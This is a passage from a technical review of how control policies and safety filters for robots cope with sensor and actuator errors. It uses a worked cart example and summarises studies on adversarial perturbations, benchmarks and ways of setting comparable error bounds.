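A continuous-time version of the cart illustrates both conditions. The cart moves at speed u and must stay below 0.5 m, so h = 0.5 − x. With α(h) = 2h, the ordinary filter allows speeds up to 2(0.5 − x). If the position reading x̂ may be off by up to 0.3 m, the measurement-robust filter allows speeds only up to 2(0.2 − x̂). It stops the cart when the reading is 0.2 m, so the true position can't exceed 0.5 m.

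For actuator errors, Kolathaya and Ames also let the designer multiply the term ‖b‖² by a weight. With a weight of 0.15, the filter allows speeds up to 2(0.5 − x) − 0.15. A constant motor error of 0.3 m/s can then push the cart to 0.575 m, which is the edge of the larger set. A designer who knows the bound on the motor error can set the filter's limit to 0.425 m, so that the larger set ends at 0.5 m.

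Without such a margin, even a small error in the command can make the state grow without bound. One plant in Kolathaya and Ames's paper follows dx/dt = −x + x²u, and x must stay at or below 2. A command of zero keeps it safe. But if x starts at 2 and a constant error of 1 enters with the command, x grows to infinity in about 0.7 time units. With their added term, x never exceeds 2.25.

Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, with a pitch reading that was always 0.2 too low. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust one. They then replaced the reading with a camera and an estimator trained on 800 images. The robust filter again kept the Segway safe, although the largest estimation error was 0.201, above the 0.2 that the filter assumed.

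The proof behind that simulation also relies on estimates of L_a, L_α and L_b, which Dean and colleagues took from the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a grid. The true function may be steeper between those points, so the estimates may be too low. They also note that designers often let the filter relax its condition slightly when no command satisfies it, and a relaxed condition no longer guarantees safety.

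*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) connects the two families by converting measurement errors into command errors, much as the earlier argument about Lipschitz bounds did. It also warns that a filter with very large safety terms reacts drastically to tiny changes in the state. Such a filter turns a small sensor error into a large command error, so adding margin doesn't always help.

### Larger plants in 2025 and 2026

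Barrier methods can handle plants with too many states for a grid, but their guarantees often become conditional. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated a drone with 12 states and found that filters which add a fixed margin at the estimated state tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. Filters that search for a single command safe in every possible state can become too cautious. For example, if an obstacle may be slightly to the left or right, no single turn avoids both positions, and the drone may stop.

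One compromise is for the safety filter to assume the worst case over all possible states for the drone's own motion, but use the estimated state to decide which way to steer. This prevented collisions in the simulations. After choosing a command, the filter can check whether it would still satisfy the barrier condition in the worst possible state. The certificate holds only if this check succeeds, and the check is likely to fail when an obstacle may be on either side of the drone.

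Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. The network was faster and less conservative, and it guided a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot through obstacles despite position errors that led to collisions when the robot used an ordinary filter. This version has no formal guarantee, so the successful hardware test doesn't prove that the robot will avoid collisions under every position error within the bounds.

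*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to actuator errors on a real humanoid robot. A filter adjusts the requested joint speeds so that the robot stays within its joint limits and doesn't hit itself or nearby objects. A second controller then calculates the motor torques. The filter treats any difference between requested and actual joint speeds as an error in its command.

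The proof stays manageable because the filter needs only a model of the robot's geometry. But the guarantee holds for the full robot only if the second controller keeps the speed error within a known bound. The researchers chose cautious filter settings to allow for this error. The robot stayed within its limits while walking, balancing on one leg and following a human operator.

### What the proof assumes about the plant

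A certificate applies only to the plant model used in the proof. The cart's certified range of 0.30 m holds on level ground. On a slope that makes the cart drift at 0.2 m/s, it moves another 0.02 m at each step, and the largest distance rises to 0.40 m. The tester can include the slope as a disturbance w and repeat the proof, but must first recognise that slopes matter.

A proof must also account for the time between commands. The cart receives a command every 0.1 seconds, and at a gain of 15, sensor offsets of up to 0.3 m can move it 0.90 m from its target, which exceeds the 0.5 m limit. A model in which the policy reacts continuously would not show this failure, because the same offsets would keep the cart within 0.3 m of its target at any gain. Barrier conditions in continuous time therefore need an extra margin for the movement between commands.

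The perturbation bound has to cover the errors that the plant will meet. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists delays, saturation, rounding and slow actuators among the reasons a plant may not receive the command that the policy issued, and adds that wrong state measurements cause further command errors. The bound on d in an input-to-state certificate therefore has to cover the effects of faulty sensors as well as faulty motors.

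## Experiments that apply both kinds of perturbation to the same policy

In the cart example, raising the gain made the cart less sensitive to motor errors but, beyond a certain point, far more sensitive to position errors. Finding out whether trained policies behave the same way requires testing each one under both kinds of perturbation and measuring the same outcome each time. Few experiments do this. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that learn a model of their surroundings, observes that most attack research covers policies without such a model, or general attacks on observations. It mentions vision-language-action policies, which turn images and written instructions into robot commands, only as an example of how attacks on perception can endanger control.

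### Early attacks on several parts of the loop

In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues distinguished errors in sensor readings, direct shifts of the true state, and changes to physical parameters such as mass and friction. They trained some policies against state shifts and others against parameters that varied between 50 and 150 percent of their normal values. The policies controlled a simulated pendulum and three simulated walking robots.

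On the pendulum, small state shifts easily disrupted an ordinary policy, but training with random or adversarial shifts made it much more robust. Training with altered parameters also helped, though Mandlekar and colleagues could not tell whether adversarial changes worked substantially better than random ones. They omitted their results for false sensor readings to save space, so the paper doesn't show whether the policies would rank differently under those errors. They also suggest that noisy sensors make random state shifts likely in practice, although a noisy sensor doesn't move the robot.

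The 2019 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested attacks on readings, commands and dynamics on the same five tasks, except that it did not attack the dynamics of its two video games. The table gives the results for two simulated robots, with reward figures from the 2022 version. The readings were scaled from 0 to 1, and the dynamics attack could change body masses and inertias by up to 10 percent. This attack was meant to bring the robot to a chosen failed state, such as Hopper turned over, so a smaller distance to that state means a more successful attack.

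| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without perturbation | 8,257 | 3,061 |
| Reward, reading errors up to 0.005 | 3,448 | 1,703 |
| Reward, reading errors up to 0.01 | 980 | 1,687 |
| Distance from failed state, random masses | 7.91 | 1.89 |
| Distance from failed state, masses found by a trained adversary | 5.76 | 0.0017 |

At the larger sensor reading error, HalfCheetah lost 88 percent of its reward and Hopper lost 45 percent, whereas the altered masses brought only Hopper almost exactly to its failed state. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first test measured reward and the second measured the distance between two states, which can't be compared across robots. They therefore don't establish that HalfCheetah is more sensitive to sensor errors and Hopper to changed dynamics, though this might be the case. Recording the reward or the number of falls in both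 tests would have allowed a direct comparison.

The 2019 version also reports that attacks on the commands were effective, and more effective with a larger bound. For policies that pick commands from a list, however, this attack changes the value the network assigns to each command, so it affects which one the policy chooses. A faulty motor changes what happens after that choice.

The 2022 version drops the command attack and adds a physical robot, a small Anki Vector that could drive forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers printed an image designed to make the robot choose a bad command, then tested it from 50 viewing angles. With the image straight ahead, the attack succeeded at 55 percent of the angles when the researchers knew the policy's internals and 50 percent when they could only query it. With the image in other positions, the rates were between 29 and 48 percent. This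 is a sensor test even though the printed image is a physical object, because the robot's motors and the floor behave normally.

### A comparison on one cart and pole

*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) gives a more direct comparison. It tested four policies on balancing a pole on a cart, using the test suite by Yuan and colleagues. Two were trained with ordinary methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The other two were trained against disturbing forces, one with the method of Pinto and colleagues (RARL) and one with a group of adversaries (RAP). Without disturbances, all four performed about equally well.

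Glossop then applied disturbances to the top of the pole, the motor command or the sensor readings, and increased them until the policies failed. Each result is an average over 25 runs of at most 250 steps, all from the same starting state. The table shows which policies did best.

| Pattern | Force on the pole | Error in the command | Error in the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | PPO, slightly | RARL | PPO |
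| Step (sudden and lasting) | PPO, slightly | PPO | PPO |
| Impulse (two steps long) | PPO | PPO and SAC | No policy affected |
| Sawtooth wave | Little difference | PPO | All policies fail |

The ranking of the algorithms changes with the location of the disturbance. Under white noise, RARL did best when the noise was in the commands, but PPO did best when it was in the readings. The disturbance's pattern over time mattered at least as much. RARL no longer did best on commands when the disturbance was a lasting step, and PPO tolerated such a step up to about 5 N. Yet Glossop's illustration of a two-step impulse on the same channel uses 110 N.

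Even very large impulses in the readings had no visible effect. Glossop suggests that the impulses were too short. Command saturation may also have limited their effect.

The score behind these rankings depends on how many steps a run lasts, and Glossop notes that SAC sometimes scored higher than the others because it failed sooner. Counting fallen poles would avoid this problem. The study also covers only one simple plant, and small differences between policies might not hold from a different starting state.

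### Training on one side and testing on the other

Glossop also trained PPO and RAP with white noise and tested them with noise in the same place as in training. Training with noise in the commands did not generally improve the policies, and training with noise in the readings reduced the reward almost to zero. Training with noise in the forces helped slightly at high noise levels, but the policies trained without noise still did best overall. Training PPO for up to twice as long did not change this.

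None of these experiments trained a policy against sensor errors and then tested it against actuator errors, or the reverse. Tessler and colleagues reported success with altered masses, and Pinto and colleagues with altered mass and friction, after training policies with disturbed commands or forces. Both the training and the tests changed the dynamics but left the sensor readings accurate.

In the cart example, a policy trained to be robust to one kind of error may not be robust to the other. Training against motor errors alone favours a high gain, which can make the cart more vulnerable to sensor errors. Training against sensor errors alone can favour a policy that barely reacts to its readings and is therefore slow to correct for a weak motor.

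Mandlekar and colleagues measured the average squared size of their policies' commands in an undisturbed simulation. Adversarial training against altered parameters reduced this figure from 1.41 to 0.015 on the pendulum but raised it from 2.15 to 4.61 on Hopper. Large commands don't prove that a policy overreacts to sensor errors, but the contrast suggests that the same training can change different policies in opposite ways. Finding out how it changed a particular policy requires testing that policy with both sensor and actuator perturbations.

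### Making the two bounds comparable

Glossop concludes that the policies tolerate disturbed commands but often struggle more with disturbed dynamics and readings. This conclusion depends on the size of each disturbance, and Glossop set the range for each test by hand. Doubling the range of the command errors would have made the same policies look more fragile to actuator errors. The ranges also can't be compared directly, because the command errors were in newtons, while the reading errors were in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Even the two tests in newtons differ, because 1 N at the top of the pole tips it directly, while 1 N on the cart acts on the pole only through the cart's motion.

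Ranking several policies under one kind of perturbation doesn't have this problem, as long as they all face the same physical bound. The problem arises when someone claims that a policy is more fragile to its sensors than to its actuators. A tester can choose the two bounds on a common basis in three ways:

- **Equal probability:** real errors exceed both bounds equally often.
- **Equal shift in the applied command:** the largest sensor error changes the command by as much as the largest actuator error does.
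- **Equal share of the physical limit:** each bound is the same percentage of the sensor's range or the actuator's maximum output.

The table shows all three applied to the cart with a gain of 2. In this invented example, position errors above 0.05 m and motor errors above 0.4 m/s each occur once in 1,000 hours, the sensor measures up to 5 m in either direction, and the motor can deliver 2 m/s.

| Basis | Sensor bound | Motor bound | Worst distance, sensor | Worst distance, motor |
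|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 0.05 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Equal shift in the command | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Equal share (10 percent) | 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |

Depending on the basis for comparison, the same cart is four times as vulnerable to motor errors as to sensor errors, equally vulnerable to both, or five times as vulnerable to sensor errors. For safety decisions about noise and ordinary faults, comparing errors of equal probability is the most useful, because it reflects what the plant will encounter. However, this requires good records of rare errors, and it doesn't suit attacks, because an attacker chooses the error.

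Choosing sensor and actuator errors that shift the command equally helps to explain a failure. The two tests must give the same result for a policy that converts one reading into one command and has no memory, so any difference comes from something else, such as an integral term or the direction of the error in a plant with several channels. This method is unfair for ranking policies, because the sensor bound then depends on the policy. To match a motor error of 0.4 m/s, a cart with a gain of 0.5 would be tested with sensor errors of 0.8 m, and one with a gain of 10 with errors of only 0.04 m.

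Setting each perturbation bound to the same fraction of the sensor's or actuator's range requires only datasheets, but a sensor's range is a poor guide to its accuracy. Replacing a sensor that has a 5 m range with an equally accurate one that has a 50 m range would make the allowed error ten times as large. The method is better suited to modeling an attacker who has taken over a channel and can use a large part of its range.

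### Failures that no controller could avoid

Any method of setting the bounds may allow a perturbation that no policy can withstand. If a slope pushes the cart at 2.5 m/s and the motor can deliver only 2 m/s, the cart passes its 0.5 m limit in just over a second. A failure in this test means that the motor is too weak or the bound is too large, and it gives no information about the policy.

A sensor error can also make a task impossible. If offsets can reach 0.6 m, an adversary can make the sensor read 0 wherever the cart is within its 0.5 m limit. Suppose the cart also drifts slowly in a direction the policy doesn't know. The readings are the same whichever way it drifts, so no policy can guarantee that the cart stays within the limit. A controller that received the true position could easily keep it there.

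The way to check whether a failure was unavoidable depends on the kind of perturbation. Under a dynamics perturbation, a failure was unavoidable if even a controller with exact readings and advance knowledge of every disturbance would have failed. Under a sensor perturbation, the tester must compare the policy with others that receive the same false readings, and can do so by training a new policy against the recorded adversary. If the new policy stays safe, the original failure was avoidable. If it fails, the original failure may still have been avoidable, because the training may have been too weak.

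The result of the check also depends on when it starts. A car that follows another too closely may be unable to avoid a collision once the car ahead brakes. If the policy chose that gap, the collision still counts as a failure of the policy, so the tester should repeat the check from an earlier moment.

### Attacks that leave part of the return

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from strong perturbations because many nearby positions lead to similar outcomes. If an adversary completely corrupts the readings or the dynamics while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route gives only slightly less reward, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route,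 the perturbation has to stay weak enough for the agent to recover, or training fails.

Their solution is to adjust the size of the perturbation to the situation. Let Q(s, a) be the best achievable return after command a in state s. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and command,

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Q_clean is the best return without perturbation, and Q_worst is the best return against the worst attack within the bound. Q_attack is the return of a policy that has adapted to a given attack. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, an attack is allowed only if Q_attack is at least 68. An α of 0 allows every attack within the bound, and an α of 1 allows only attacks that do not reduce the return of an adapted policy below Q_clean.

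The value of α also affects which risks a policy learns to avoid. Roughly, the policy switches to a safer command if the gain in worst-case return is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in undisturbed return. With α = 0.6, it takes a detour that lowers undisturbed return by 10 only if the detour raises worst-case return by more than 15. If the bound is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route is better in the worst case, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer a safer one.

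In a small grid world with perturbed dynamics, a policy computed for the full worst case avoided the path to the goal. A policy computed with α = 0.3 reached the goal while still partly accounting for the perturbations.

For neural networks, Schott and colleagues can't compute the best adapted policy, so they use a delayed copy of the policy being trained as a reference. A critic estimates the return for 40 candidate perturbation sizes, and the method finds the largest one that still meets the condition. The size used in training is random and exceeds this value about 1 percent of the time, so the condition holds only approximately.

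They tested the method on HalfCheetah with false readings only. They continued training a trained policy for 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Policies trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over the whole range of offsets, and 0.6 worked best. Training with one fixed offset size produced specialists that did poorly when the test offsets were much larger or smaller. Training with randomly chosen sizes gave broader robustness, but the policy with α = 0.6 generally earned higher rewards, both with and without offsets, though in some tests a specialist slightly outperformed it at particular sizes.

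These results support using the method to train against sensor errors. Schott and colleagues leave experiments with neural networks and perturbed dynamics for future work, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to actuator errors.

The method has a serious drawback in safety tests, because a real hazard can make the task unsolvable. For example, a robot whose only route crosses a bridge may meet a gust strong enough to blow it off. If the physical bounds allow such a gust, a test that scales it down will miss a possible accident. The operator needs to know about the hazard because it may be possible to address it without changing the policy, for example with a stronger motor, a railing or a rule against crossing in high winds.

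Preserving reward also does not guarantee safety. If a robot's reward depends only on its speed, an attack that pushes it out of its permitted corridor without slowing it down does not reduce its return. The attack therefore satisfies the condition for every α, even if no policy could have kept the robot inside the corridor.

A tester can use scaled perturbations to compare policies in situations where a better policy could have succeeded, and run a separate test at the full physical bound to find which hazards remain. The report can list the unavoidable failures under their own heading instead of removing them.

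### Sensor and actuator errors at the same time

Real faults can occur together, and the 2019 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that an attacker may gain access to several parts of a system. Gu and colleagues say that robust policies usually address only one type of disruption. Their benchmark can disturb readings, commands and the environment together, at every step, once per run or at other intervals. It includes an adversary that uses a large language model to turn a description of the task, the current state and the reward into a disturbed value, such as a false state. In their evaluation, current methods often fell short on difficult tasks even when only one part of the control loop was disturbed.

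For a linear plant and policy without saturation, the combined result can be calculated from separate tests because the worst-case distances add up. With a gain of 2, sensor offsets of 0.3 m move the cart by up to 0.30 m, and motor errors of 0.5 m/s move it by up to 0.25 m. If the cart is allowed to move at most 0.5 m, it passes each test separately, but both errors together can move it by 0.55 m.

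Saturation can make the combination much worse than the sum. Take an unstable plant that moves away from its target at a speed equal to its distance x, and a policy that commands −2 times the reading:

x′ = x + 0.1(x + u)

When the motor can deliver its normal maximum of 1 m/s, a constant sensor offset of 0.3 m makes the plant settle 0.6 m from the target. If the readings are accurate but the motor can deliver only 0.5 m/s, a plant that starts at the target stays there. With both faults, the offset drives the plant towards 0.6 m, but beyond 0.5 m the weakened motor can no longer bring it back, and the distance grows without limit.

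One fault can also hide another. If a speedometer freezes at exactly 30 m/s while a car cruises on a flat road, the car keeps its speed. If the throttle weakens while the speedometer works, the integral term restores the speed. Testing each fault separately would therefore find no lasting error. But if the throttle weakens after the speedometer has frozen, the reading stays at 30 m/s, so the policy doesn't compensate and the car slows down.

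A search for the worst combination has to choose both perturbations together, because two independent adversaries may partly cancel each other. For example, one may make the cart's policy command too high a speed while the other reduces the motor's output. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Testing each of Walker2d's 17 readings with each of its six joints takes 102 searches, even with only one type of fault per channel.

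The tester can use failure probabilities to decide which combinations of faults to include. If a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and a motor once in 100,000 hours, independent failures fall within the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if the sensor fault goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the two faults overlap about once in 10 million hours. A shared cause, such as a low battery that may weaken the motors and disturb the sensors at the same time, can make the combination far more likely still.
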